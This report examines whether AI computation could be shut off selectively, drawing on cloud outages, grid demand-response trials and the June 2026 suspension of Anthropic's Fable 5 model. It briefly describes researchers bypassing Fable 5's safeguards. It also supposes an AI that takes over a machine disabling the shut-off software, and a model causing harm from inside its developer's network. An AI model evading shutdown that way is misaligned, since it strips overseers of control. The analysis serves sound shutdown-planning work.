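In a smaller accident at AWS on 7 May 2026, several cooling units failed at once in a data hall in northern Virginia, and the affected racks shut down because of the heat. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost its transaction services for nearly seven hours, according to Quartz (2026). The failure also affected the derivatives exchange CME Group and the betting company FanDuel, as The Next Web's *Coinbase cut 700 jobs on Monday, lost $394 million on Thursday* reports.

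AWS said that the outage affected only one zone, while Coinbase initially said that failures had spread across several. Coinbase's later investigation helps explain the difference. InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading* (2026) reports that Coinbase had tied its matching engine, the software that pairs buyers with sellers, closely to the zone that failed, and that its internal messaging systems then failed as well. AWS may have contained the physical damage to one zone, but Coinbase's own software spread the effects further.

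Even with a perfect map of AWS's buildings, nobody cutting power to that hall could have predicted how much of Coinbase would stop without also knowing how Coinbase had built its software.

### Removals that went too far

Operators can also cause an outage while trying to remove only a few servers. In February 2017, AWS engineers were investigating why the billing system for S3, AWS's storage service, was running slowly. An authorised engineer, following an established procedure, ran a command to take a small number of servers out of use but entered part of it incorrectly. The command removed many more servers than intended and disrupted S3 in northern Virginia, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*.

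Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, made a similar mistake in February 2026. Haranas describes a cleanup job that was meant to remove unused blocks of customers' internet addresses but treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, roughly a quarter of the total, before engineers stopped it. The outage lasted six hours.

These accidents are perhaps the closest precedent for a selective shut-off that goes wrong. An order to stop one developer's AI might require a command that covers thousands of servers, and an error in the list of servers could stop a bank's as well. The risk would be greater if staff had never used the command before and were working in a hurry. Staff could reduce the risk by listing the servers that the command would stop, checking for any that don't belong, and stopping a small group first.

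### AI and bank outages without a wider cloud failure

AI services also fail while the rest of the cloud seems to keep working. Haranas's list of the year's ten biggest outages includes several Claude outages in August 2026 and a Gemini outage, separately from the failures of AWS and of Google's London region. Neither AWS entry is from August. If Claude's outages had taken many banks' servers down with them, the list would probably include a major hosting failure from that month. This indirect evidence suggests that a widely used model can stop without stopping the ordinary cloud services around it.

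Smaller failures support the same conclusion. outages.live counted 47 incidents at Anthropic in the 90 days to 12 November 2026, on 41 different days, with a median duration of 42 minutes. Hosting for banks clearly did not fail that often. Many of the incidents were partial, though, and the Microsoft connector fault is one of the 47. They are good evidence that brief problems with a model rarely spread to other services, but much weaker evidence about withdrawing a model completely for weeks. The ordered withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model is a closer test of that.

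If a bank refuses a payment because its fraud check cannot reach an AI model, the AI developer's incident report would not normally mention it, since the refusal happens in the bank's own software.

Several racks lost power at the us-central1 site of Nebius, a specialised AI cloud, on 10 March 2026. Planned maintenance had left some equipment temporarily dependent on batteries, and switches then failed during the transfer to another supply, according to Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis*. An outage at a company that mainly hosts AI, like one at a dedicated AI campus, would probably disrupt few hospital databases or payment systems.

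A bank can also fail because of a fault outside the cloud. On 16 November 2026, JPMorgan Chase customers could not log in or move money for much of the day. Kerravala reports that the bank blamed a software bug in its on-premises systems, meaning equipment it runs itself. Customers of other banks also had trouble with payments to and from Chase. The banks were linked through payments, and cutting off AI at a cloud provider would not have triggered the failure.

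Chase's failure came four days after Microsoft's outage began, and the human resources software company Workday, US air traffic control, United Airlines and Apple all had serious outages the same week. None of these failures appears to have been related to the others. If somebody had switched off a frontier model that week, the public might well have blamed the shut-off for all of them. Investigators would have to confirm from logs that a service had called the missing model, or used the same failed equipment, before attributing its failure to the shut-off.

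### How a deliberate shut-off would differ

A planned shut-off could avoid some of the kinds of damage seen in these accidents. In London, most of the delay came after the power had returned, while storage devices recovered from their sudden stop. With even half an hour's warning, Google could have saved data, moved traffic gradually and shut down the devices in order. It could also have moved the two misplaced copies of Apigee's data, if anyone had spotted the error.

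However, a warning does not create spare capacity. During a heatwave in July 2022, cooling systems failed at another of Google's London buildings. Engineers spent the day trying to fix them, then powered down the zone at 6 p.m. to protect the equipment, according to IT Pro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures*. Several services then became largely unavailable across the region. Although the engineers had hours of warning, they did not use that time to prepare customers for an orderly shutdown.

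In July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage dip led to a cooling failure at a data centre in the Netherlands that hosts some of Google's specialised services. Google deliberately shut down servers there to prevent damage, according to notices copied in Pingoru's *Google incident* (2026). The interruption lasted nearly 15 hours (Google Cloud, 2026). Google had no workaround for customers who used only that site, but told those with systems in several regions to send their traffic elsewhere. The effect on customers depended more on their own preparations than on Google's decision to turn off the machines.

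An AI-only shut-off would leave banks' general servers running, but users of the AI would look for alternatives. If they all switched to another model at once, that model could become overloaded, much as the surviving zones in London did. A provider could limit this by refusing new requests or giving priority to essential users.

Published outages also give a biased picture of how often failures spread. AWS commits to a public report only when an event has broad and significant effects, so a failure contained by the zones may never produce one. Each case that does become public involves some failure of containment or a great deal of physical damage, so these cases don't show that most building failures disrupt a whole region. As of July 2026, AWS's list of public reports had none on the drone strikes or the May cooling failure, so the evidence on both comes from brief status notices, customers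 and the press.

None of these accidents stopped everything a hyperscaler runs. In each physical failure, the provider still had working regions and engineers who could log in, and customers usually had somewhere else to run their services. Even Microsoft's worldwide outage mainly affected one family of products. Shutting off all of AWS or Azure would remove those means of recovery at the same time, and could do far more damage than separate regional outages combined.

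A longer shut-off could also leave some customers without access to their data. Two months after the Gulf strikes, AWS warned customers that its UAE region would need several more months to return to normal, according to heise online's *After drone attack*. Some software there still worked, but AWS had suspended billing and recommended that all customers leave the region. In Bahrain, customers of the database company MongoDB could not change, move or restore their systems in April, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). AWS later concluded that it could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones, according to a notice copied by Sentivel. Deliberately cutting the power would not destroy equipment as the strikes did, but customers without a copy elsewhere could not use their data until the power returned.

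Some organisations had a copy or could have made one, but the law did not let them use it abroad. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that government agencies, banks and health providers in the Gulf had to keep their data within national borders, so they could not move to a working AWS region in another country. A bank can send customers to its branches for a day or two, but not for several months. A government that ordered a shared region shut off to stop AI might also have to relax its rules on where hospitals and banks keep their data.

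## Trials that cut AI power use while other services ran

Electricity grids come under strain when demand peaks or a power station fails. Under an arrangement called demand response, large customers use less power at these times in return for payment, lower rates or a faster grid connection. A data centre that does this by slowing only its AI work carries out a small, temporary selective shut-off, which engineers plan in advance and measure throughout. The trials so far provide evidence mainly about accelerator clusters and individual jobs within them.

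### The Phoenix trial

The best-documented trial took place in May 2025 at a data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, in one of Oracle's commercial cloud regions. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun et al., 2025) describes how software from the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs by 25% for three hours. At their typical maximum of 400 watts each, the GPUs draw about 102 kW in total, so the saving was at most about 26 kW.

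Two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project, required the cluster to reduce its power gradually over 15 minutes, stay 25% below its average for three hours, then return to normal over another 15 minutes without exceeding its earlier level. It did so on 1 May, during Arizona Public Service's peak, and on 3 May, during Salt River Project's.

The team labelled each job according to how much its user could tolerate a slowdown. "Flex 0" jobs had to keep their full speed. Flex 1 jobs could lose up to 10% of their average speed over three to six hours, Flex 2 jobs 25% and Flex 3 jobs 50%. The software could then reduce power in three ways:

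- **Capping** a GPU's power makes it run more slowly. A mild cap costs little speed, but the loss grows as the cap tightens.
- **Pausing** a job, once it has saved a checkpoint, cuts far more power.
- **Shrinking** a job onto fewer GPUs lets it continue at a lower speed.

On 1 May the software paused some jobs and shrank others. On 3 May it combined pausing with power caps. Both times it spread the slowdown across the jobs in proportion to what their labels allowed. The team also tried a "greedy" policy that started with the most flexible jobs and so disturbed fewer jobs overall. That policy is closer to an AI shut-off, in which some jobs stop and the rest run as before.

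The team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs in total, and every job stayed within its limit, but a Flex 3 job could lose half its speed and still count as a success. In a six-hour experiment, the software could in principle have stopped such a job for three hours.

The results also depended on the mix of jobs. The team tested four mixes, each on 32 eight-GPU machines. The last column shows how far power on the unprotected machines would have to fall to cut total power by 25%, if every machine normally drew the same amount.

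| Mix | Training or fine-tuning | Inference | Protected (Flex 0) | Cut needed on the other machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 machines | 6 machines | 6 machines | 31% |
| 2 | 18 machines | 14 machines | 14 machines | 44% |
| 3 | 16 machines | 16 machines | None | 25% |
| 4 | 28 machines | 4 machines | 4 machines | 29% |

In three of the mixes, all the inference was protected. In the second, even if the software had paused every other job, 44% of the machines would still have been running AI. Colangelo and colleagues list real-time inference among the jobs they did not modify, and suggest moving such work to another site instead.

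The trial took place under favourable conditions. The team chose the jobs, built them from publicly available models and measured beforehand how each one responded to power limits. Ten of the paper's fifteen authors worked for Emerald AI, which makes the software, though others came from Salt River Project and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body.

For a bank in the same building, the main limitation is that the team measured only the GPUs' power and the jobs' speed. Other customers probably noticed nothing, because the software sent its commands to the cluster's own machines and had no obvious way to disrupt a neighbour's database, but the trial did not test this.

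### Later trials

Emerald AI and its partners have completed four more trials. *Increasing Compute Density Agentic and Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presentation published by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, lists them with the number of GPUs in each. It gives the Phoenix cut as 40%, but the far more detailed research paper on that trial reports 25%.

| Trial | GPUs | What it added |
|---|---|---|
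| Phoenix | 256 | First trial |
| Chicago | 80 | Jobs the software did not know in advance |
| London | 96 | Orders directly from a grid operator |
| Virginia and Chicago | 160 | Inference moved between sites |
| Oregon | 144 | Orders from a utility, with real workloads |

No later trial used more GPUs than the first, although newer GPUs each draw more power. The London cluster drew 130 kW, about 1/8,000 of the IT power at Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

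The **London** trial was the hardest test of speed. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, reports that National Grid and EPRI sent 22 orders over five days in December 2025, some without warning. A scheduler started jobs at random, so the software could not plan around them. The cluster cut its power by 30% within 40 seconds of one surprise order, and by 40% in about a minute after another. In a ten-hour test, the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal speed.

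Those jobs were mostly fine-tuning runs on public models, and Nebius was still bringing the site into service. The trial is strong evidence that an operator can slow AI work quickly, but it involved no customers waiting for a chatbot's reply. Latitude Media's *Emerald AI integrates with NVIDIA DSX Flex* reports that the cluster in the longer Oregon trial sustained its response through a 24-hour emergency event.

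The trial in **Virginia and Chicago** tested inference. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* describes two Oracle clusters, each with 80 GPUs, that ran the same language model behind a shared load balancer. Engineers limited each GPU in Virginia to 375 watts for three hours. As replies from Virginia slowed, the load balancer moved about 10% of the traffic to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. In Virginia, the average wait for the first piece of a reply grew by only about 30 milliseconds. A benchmarking program generated the requests, so this trial also involved no real customers.

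Demand on the Virginia grid fell, and the model's users would hardly have noticed. But the same result would be a failure for someone trying to stop the model, because it kept running in another state.

Much larger tests are planned. Aurora, a 96 MW site in Manassas, Virginia, is designed for about 25,000 GPUs, roughly 100 times as many as in Phoenix. Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025) calls it the first commercial rollout of the software. The World Economic Forum (2026) said in June that the site would come online later that year. In California, the City of Santa Clara has announced a pilot at a commercial data centre of several megawatts where Nvidia runs AI work. Neither project has public results yet.

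Both would test whether the software works on much more equipment. In their report on the London trial, Emerald AI and its partners note that a 100 MW site also has to coordinate cooling and airflow across thousands of GPUs. A large cut in power use could therefore affect equipment that a 130 kW trial would barely affect. But a site that runs only AI would not show how such a cut affects other services running nearby, such as a bank's.

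### Google's agreements with utilities

Google has moved beyond trials to long-term contracts. Its first demand-response schemes, in Belgium and Taiwan, delayed work that could wait, such as processing YouTube videos. In 2024 it reduced the power used by machine learning during three grid events with the utility that serves Omaha, according to Google's *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids*. Google made these cuts in response to a working utility, so they are closer to real use than the staged trials, but its account gives no figure for their size.

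The method grew out of Google software for running computing jobs when cleaner electricity was available. Michael Terrell, Google's head of advanced energy, said in E&E News' *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* that the company had built the ability to shift jobs this way into its demand response. Such schemes were rare until recently. A 2024 US Department of Energy report found no American data centres other than Google's that adjusted their operations to the grid's needs, according to Canary Media's *Google’s new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid*.

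*A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026) announced that Google had 1 GW of demand response in its contracts with American utilities by March 2026. The first two contracts were with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, and Google later added Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy. The contracts let Google limit or shift "a portion" of its machine-learning work during certain hours or times of the year.

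One gigawatt is thousands of times more than in any published trial, but it is contracted capacity, and Google has not necessarily ever cut that much AI power at once. Some of the contracts also help connect new data centres to the grid sooner, so part of the capacity may depend on buildings that are not yet fully running.

Google says there is a limit to how flexible a data centre can be, because Search, Maps and cloud customers in essential industries such as health care need high reliability. Terrell adds that the arrangement will be available only at certain locations.

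This is useful evidence for a selective shut-off, since Google is confident enough in its ability to separate urgent work from the rest to sell that ability to utilities. However, Google separates work by whether it can wait, as Borg's priorities do, so some AI is protected, including the AI used in Search. Google's contracts are therefore evidence that it can reduce some AI while essential services run, but they give little indication of whether it could stop all of it.

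### Less grid power does not always mean less AI

Google can also reduce strain on a grid without cutting its own computers' power use. In June 2026 it agreed to fund a 100 MW "virtual power plant", which coordinates many smaller customers' equipment to act like a power station, in PJM, the grid that covers much of the eastern United States. *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant* (Lutz, 2026) reports a Google executive's statement that paying other customers to shift their electricity use is often faster and cheaper than making data centres flexible. By October the plan had grown to more than 1 GW, according to *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW* (Howland, 2026). This capacity is separate from the gigawatt in Google's data-centre contracts and involves no reduction in AI.

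A data centre can also reduce its demand on the grid by switching to batteries or its own generators, and Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, lists both as options for flexible sites. The computers can keep running on that power, so a government that ordered a site to stop its AI could not use the utility's meter to confirm that the site had complied.

Even a power meter on the GPUs would not accurately measure how much computing was cut. A power cap usually reduces electricity use by more than it reduces the work done, whereas pausing a job stops its work completely while its GPUs still draw some power. The 25% power cut in Phoenix could therefore have reduced computing by more or less than 25%, depending on the methods used.

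### How much work a real AI fleet could pause

The Phoenix team chose its own jobs, so the trial can't show how much of an ordinary company's AI work could wait. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) studies this question using records from the Chinese company Alibaba, covering 155,410 GPUs over 185 days. The records contain no power readings, so Li estimated power from chip type, work type and how busy each chip was. The estimate for all the facilities combined averages 55.8 MW.

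The work running on the GPUs used about 29.4 MW of this, including 6.0 MW for low-priority jobs. Stopping those jobs would immediately save about 3.6 MW on average, because their idle GPUs would still draw 2.4 MW. That saving is 12% of the power used by the GPU work and 6% of the facilities' total.

A grid operator also needs to know how much of this reduction it can count on. For each length of cut, Li calculated the largest reduction that could have been sustained in 95% of the possible periods of that length. It was 2.5 MW for one hour, 2.3 MW for four hours and just under 2 MW for a full day. These figures assume that Alibaba could stop every low-priority job and would leave the freed GPUs empty. If Alibaba could stop only half the jobs, the figures would halve.

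Much of the gap between 12% and Phoenix's 25% comes from different judgments about which work can wait. Another third of the power for Alibaba's GPU work went to high-priority training and to inference whose results nobody was waiting for. Li left this work out because stopping a running job might mean saving, moving or restarting it. In Phoenix, however, training was the most flexible work. To cut the power used by its GPU work by a quarter, Alibaba would have to slow or interrupt jobs it had marked as important.

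The utilities chose the 25% figure in Phoenix, and Alibaba's 12% reflects the priorities it had given its jobs, so neither percentage is a physical limit on how much AI an operator can turn off. An emergency order could override both choices, though this would break promises to customers.

### From a grid request to an emergency

In some respects, stopping every AI job would be simpler than these trials, because the operator would not need to predict how each job would respond. The software in Phoenix had to make that prediction to hit a power target without slowing any job too much. The trials in Phoenix and London are good evidence that software can find the jobs in a cluster, send each one a command and measure the response within minutes or less.

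Some AI jobs cannot be delayed, which makes a complete stop harder. A training job can pause for three hours and finish about three hours late, but a bank cannot wait three hours for a fraud score before accepting or refusing a payment. The trials mostly cut work that could be made up afterwards, and when engineers did restrict inference, another site took over. The trials therefore provide almost no evidence about what happens when people lose a model they are using.

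Cooperation was also essential. The labels in Phoenix reflected what users would accept, and a user who wanted to avoid a shut-off could label every job Flex 0. The commands went to a small program that ran alongside the AI jobs on each machine. An AI system that had gained control of a machine might be able to disable that program. A breaker or network switch outside the machine would be harder to interfere with.

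The operator would also have to keep AI work from restarting. Schedulers such as Google's Borg normally fill freed machines with other waiting jobs. The trials always ended with a return to full power, and the longest reported cut lasted a day, whereas an emergency might last weeks.

A large shut-off could disturb the grid that banks and hospitals also use. In August 2019, Britain suddenly lost 1.4 GW of generation, and automatic protection cut off about 1.1 million customers to stabilise the system. Suddenly switching off a gigawatt campus would instead leave the grid with too much supply. Grid operators might handle that more easily, but the utilities in Phoenix asked for a 15-minute ramp even though the cluster drew only about 100 kW. An operator with time could shut down a large campus in stages. Laws that let grid operators disconnect large users raise the same problem of speed.

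### What a full test would look like

A full test would stop all the AI in a shared region and measure the effect on everything else. The table compares the five completed trials with that test.

| | Completed trials | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cut | Up to 40% of a cluster's power | All AI work in the region |
| Type of work | Mostly jobs that can wait, plus simulated requests | Also models that customers are using |
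| Other services | No published measurements | Payments, health records and logins, checked before, during and after |
| Other regions | One trial moved requests to another site | Checks that the model has not simply moved |
| Conditions | Prepared operator with working software | Little warning, with part of the control plane unavailable |
| Duration | Up to 24 hours | Several days, followed by a restart |

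The measurements would need to distinguish between harm through shared components, such as a slower bank database, and harm from losing the AI itself, such as a fraud check with no model to call. Better wiring could fix the first, but the second would require a fallback at the bank.

No test of this kind appears to be on public record. A provider would have good reasons to avoid one, since it would interrupt paying customers and a hidden fault could cause an outage. It would be safer to start in a new building before customers moved in, as Nebius did in London. Engineers could run test copies of a bank's payment software and a hospital's record system beside a working AI cluster, then stop the cluster in several ways, from sending software commands to opening the breakers. If the test copies kept running, engineers could repeat the test in a live zone.

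## Models and customers switched off on purpose

The trials in Phoenix and London mostly slowed AI jobs that could wait. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw a finished model worldwide while people were using it. This is the best evidence so far on shutting off a single model, the narrowest level of shut-off. Cloud providers have also cut off individual customers, which is evidence on the next level, the customer account.

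### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was meant for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Channy (2026) announced on the AWS news blog that Fable 5 was available on Amazon Bedrock in northern Virginia and Stockholm. Both locations are ordinary cloud regions that also host business systems.

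Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*.

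On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic argued that the reported weakness was minor, but disabled both models for every customer that evening.

| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the letter |
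| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01 pm | One user can still reach Fable 5 |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| 9:57 pm | The same user's automated test gets its last reply |
| 9:59 pm | The next test fails |
| 26 June | The government lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
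| 1 July, 2:50 am | Fable 5 answers a test request on Amazon Bedrock |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the letter. The outage tracker IsDown copied the two notices in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The user was the programmer Simon Willison, whose script sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute until it got an error (Willison, 2026).

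Access ended 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter, according to Willison's log. The log covers one account, and other customers may have lost access earlier or later. Anthropic has not explained how it used that time. Blocking a model is routine, so Anthropic probably spent much of the delay getting legal advice and deciding how to comply.

The log also shows that Fable 5 kept answering for more than an hour after the status page announced its suspension. The delay did little harm to ordinary customers, but it would have given anyone who wanted to misuse the model a warning and a last chance to do so. In a more serious emergency, the provider would do better to block the model first and announce the suspension afterwards.

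### How the cut reached other companies

Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic, but many customers used Fable 5 through another company. Anthropic therefore had to ask AWS to revoke access, and it also had to withdraw the model from Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry service. Some customers of those clouds build Fable 5 into products for their own users.

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and edit code, suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot assistant the same day. GitHub (2026) told customers that the other Claude models in Copilot were unaffected. Its rival GitLab still listed Fable 5 on its menu after the model became unavailable, so users who chose it got errors, and the high error rate set off alerts in GitLab's AI services. Engineers fixed this by removing Fable 5 from the software, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026), but users still had to select another model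 by hand. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that Netlify, a web-hosting company, posted a notice of failed requests about six and a half hours after Willison lost access.

These were small problems, and better software could have avoided them by switching to another model automatically. But a bank whose payment software called Fable 5 the way GitLab's did would have needed a similar repair on a Friday night.

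### What kept running

AWS told customers that they could keep using every other model on Bedrock. The copy of its notice lists only Bedrock as affected and gives no sign of trouble with databases, storage or logins. Blocking one model should not affect those services, though the notice does not include measurements of them. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft made other Claude models generally available to business customers in Foundry on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still banned.

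The clearest candidate for a side effect is a fault in Claude Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic told Fable 5 users to try instead in its error message. Opus 4.8 began returning more errors than usual at 10:03 pm, four minutes after Willison's test failed. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) lists it as a minor incident lasting 12 minutes.

A rush of users from Fable 5 could have caused this. However, IsDown's status history (2026) lists six other incidents involving Opus 4.8 in the previous two weeks, when Fable 5 was either working or not yet released, and none on the following Saturday and Sunday. The timing suggests a link, but a coincidence would not be surprising.

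### What customers lost

The reported losses were mainly in cybersecurity and software. Earlier in June, Anthropic had extended its Mythos programme to more than 150 organisations, many of which were using it to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that over a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems. A shut-off meant to prevent cyberattacks could therefore have left some essential services slightly more exposed to them, though nobody has published an estimate of this effect.

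Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the US government. It called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). As the plaintiff, Legion had an interest in making its loss sound serious.

The harm was probably limited because customers had had Fable 5 for only three days and could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. Three days is too short for most banks or hospitals to test a model, let alone rely on it. An order covering every frontier model would remove those substitutes, and an order against a model that had been on sale for a year would affect many more finished products. The mild effects in June 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what either order would do.

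Substitutes can also help the people a shut-off is meant to stop. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found for Amazon's researchers. Anthropic had an interest in this result too, but if the result is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have found the same vulnerabilities with a model still on sale.

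### Why a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models. Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

According to R Street, an American think tank, the difficulty is that people who sign up for an AI service give an email address but not their nationality. Their internet address indicates roughly where they are, but they can disguise it with a virtual private network, which is cheap and widely used. Even an accurate location would not have been enough, because the rule also applied to foreigners in the United States, such as an engineer working in San Francisco.

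Business accounts made the problem worse because a company may send requests from thousands of employees, or from its own customers, through one account. Anthropic can identify the account but not necessarily the person behind each request. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in its guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that the rule could also cover automated systems that send requests on behalf of foreign employees.

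Because every request specifies a model, the cut could be limited to the intended models, but it could not separate users precisely by nationality, which requests do not include. An order meant to protect essential services would face the same problem. A government might want to block a model for everyone except hospitals and payment companies, but a provider can do this only if it knows which accounts belong to them, including those that use the model through a reseller. Otherwise, it would have to choose between cutting off some hospitals and leaving the model available to users the government wanted to stop.

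The government may not have considered such effects in detail. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Departments that oversee banks or hospitals might have known more about who would be affected.

### How access returned

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let the first users return to Mythos 5. They were a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained off for everyone, according to Axios' *Commerce Department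 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

This list made possible what Anthropic could not do on the first night, because it identified users by organisation, which a provider can match to accounts. But the list took two weeks. A list prepared before an emergency could let a provider keep a model running for essential users from the start, if the model was safe enough for them.

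The full return came after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead in the same conversation. This is an even narrower kind of shut-off, since it stops only one use of a model.

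Anthropic restored its own services on 1 July and promised that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes tests that Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, ran that day. Fable 5 answered a request routed within the United States just over 18 days after Willison had lost access. Requests that used worldwide routing or a newer Bedrock interface failed, and the tester could not establish why.

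The regions where Bedrock listed the model had also changed, from northern Virginia and Stockholm before the suspension to northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo when the tester checked afterwards. An order issued in June to switch off particular buildings might have been out of date by July.

### Stopping a service and stopping computation

Willison's last request failed with an error message that Fable 5 was not available. The error shows that Anthropic had stopped accepting his requests, but not what happened to the accelerators that had been processing them. Stopping a service means refusing to let customers use a model, whereas stopping computation means that the accelerators stop working, or at least stop running that model. There are several distinct steps between the two.

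| Step | What it stops | What could still happen | In June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse customers' requests | Outside use of the model | The developer runs the model itself | Done |
| Remove the model from the accelerators' memory | Every use of those copies | The same chips run other AI | Not disclosed |
| Switch off the accelerators | All AI on those chips | Someone loads the model on other chips | Not reported |
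| Delete every copy of the model's files | That model, unless somebody trains it again | Other models continue | Not done, since the model returned |

Fable 5 almost certainly kept running somewhere. Anthropic reported how often the improved safeguards stopped the technique and what the model still revealed when they did not, which would be hard to establish without running it. Government researchers also tested the old and new safeguards. The order permitted such work because it restricted who could use the models and did not limit computing.

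Other AI work probably took over any chips that Fable 5 no longer used. Customers who moved to Opus 4.8 created more work for the accelerators that ran it, and Anthropic was short of computing capacity. In July, in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) blamed this shortage for the company's earlier plan to restrict subscribers' access to Fable 5, and wondered whether Anthropic would have to reduce its training to serve them. The reverse could have happened in June, when fewer requests for Fable 5 would have freed chips for training its successor. Nobody has published figures on Anthropic's power use or chip activity during the suspension, so total AI computation could have fallen, stayed level or risen.

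This hardly mattered for the danger the government had in mind, which was that foreign users would get the model to help with cyberattacks. Refusing their requests would prevent that. It would be much less useful against a model that was itself causing harm from inside its developer's network, or against a training run that was about to produce a more dangerous model, because neither depends on customers' requests. Someone would have to stop the jobs or the chips, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 did not test whether they could do that without disturbing other services.

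### Customers cut off by their cloud provider

Suspending a customer's account can stop computation as well as access, because it may also shut down the customer's rented servers. Three well-known suspensions differed greatly in speed and scope.

| | Parler, 2021 | Nayara Energy, 2025 | Israeli military unit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | AWS | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Speed | About a day's notice | Four days after EU sanctions | Seven weeks after a press report |
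| Scope | All hosting | Email, Teams and company data | Some storage and AI services |
| Reversal | None, but back online with another host after five weeks | About eight days later | None at the time |
| Main side effect | The site went offline | Staff lost everyday office tools | The unit had reportedly already moved its data |

**Parler** was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, AWS told Parler that the company had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence, and suspended its account at the end of 10 January. AWS offered to preserve the data so that Parler could move it. A judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, and Parler returned on 15 February with a different host. Other suppliers had also dropped Parler around the same time, so AWS was not the only cause of its five weeks offline.

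Parler had no fallback, so suspending its account took the whole business offline, while other customers on the same cloud kept running. The case is old and did not involve frontier AI, but if Parler had been a bank with an AI system in the same account, suspending the account to stop the AI would also have stopped the bank.

**Nayara Energy** is closer to an essential service. It runs one of India's largest oil refineries and thousands of filling stations, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft, an American company, suspended its services to Nayara. Employees lost access to Outlook and Teams, and Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data even though it had paid for the licences. It sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July.

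The refinery's control systems are separate from office email, so the suspension did not directly shut it down. Nayara reduced production around that time, but the sanctions had also made it hard to find ships and buyers, so the reduction is poor evidence of the harm from losing Microsoft's services. The week without email is better evidence that a provider can cut off an important company for reasons unrelated to that company's computing, and that a court case can quickly put pressure on the provider to reverse the decision. An AI developer could also sue if it thought a shut-off was unjustified.

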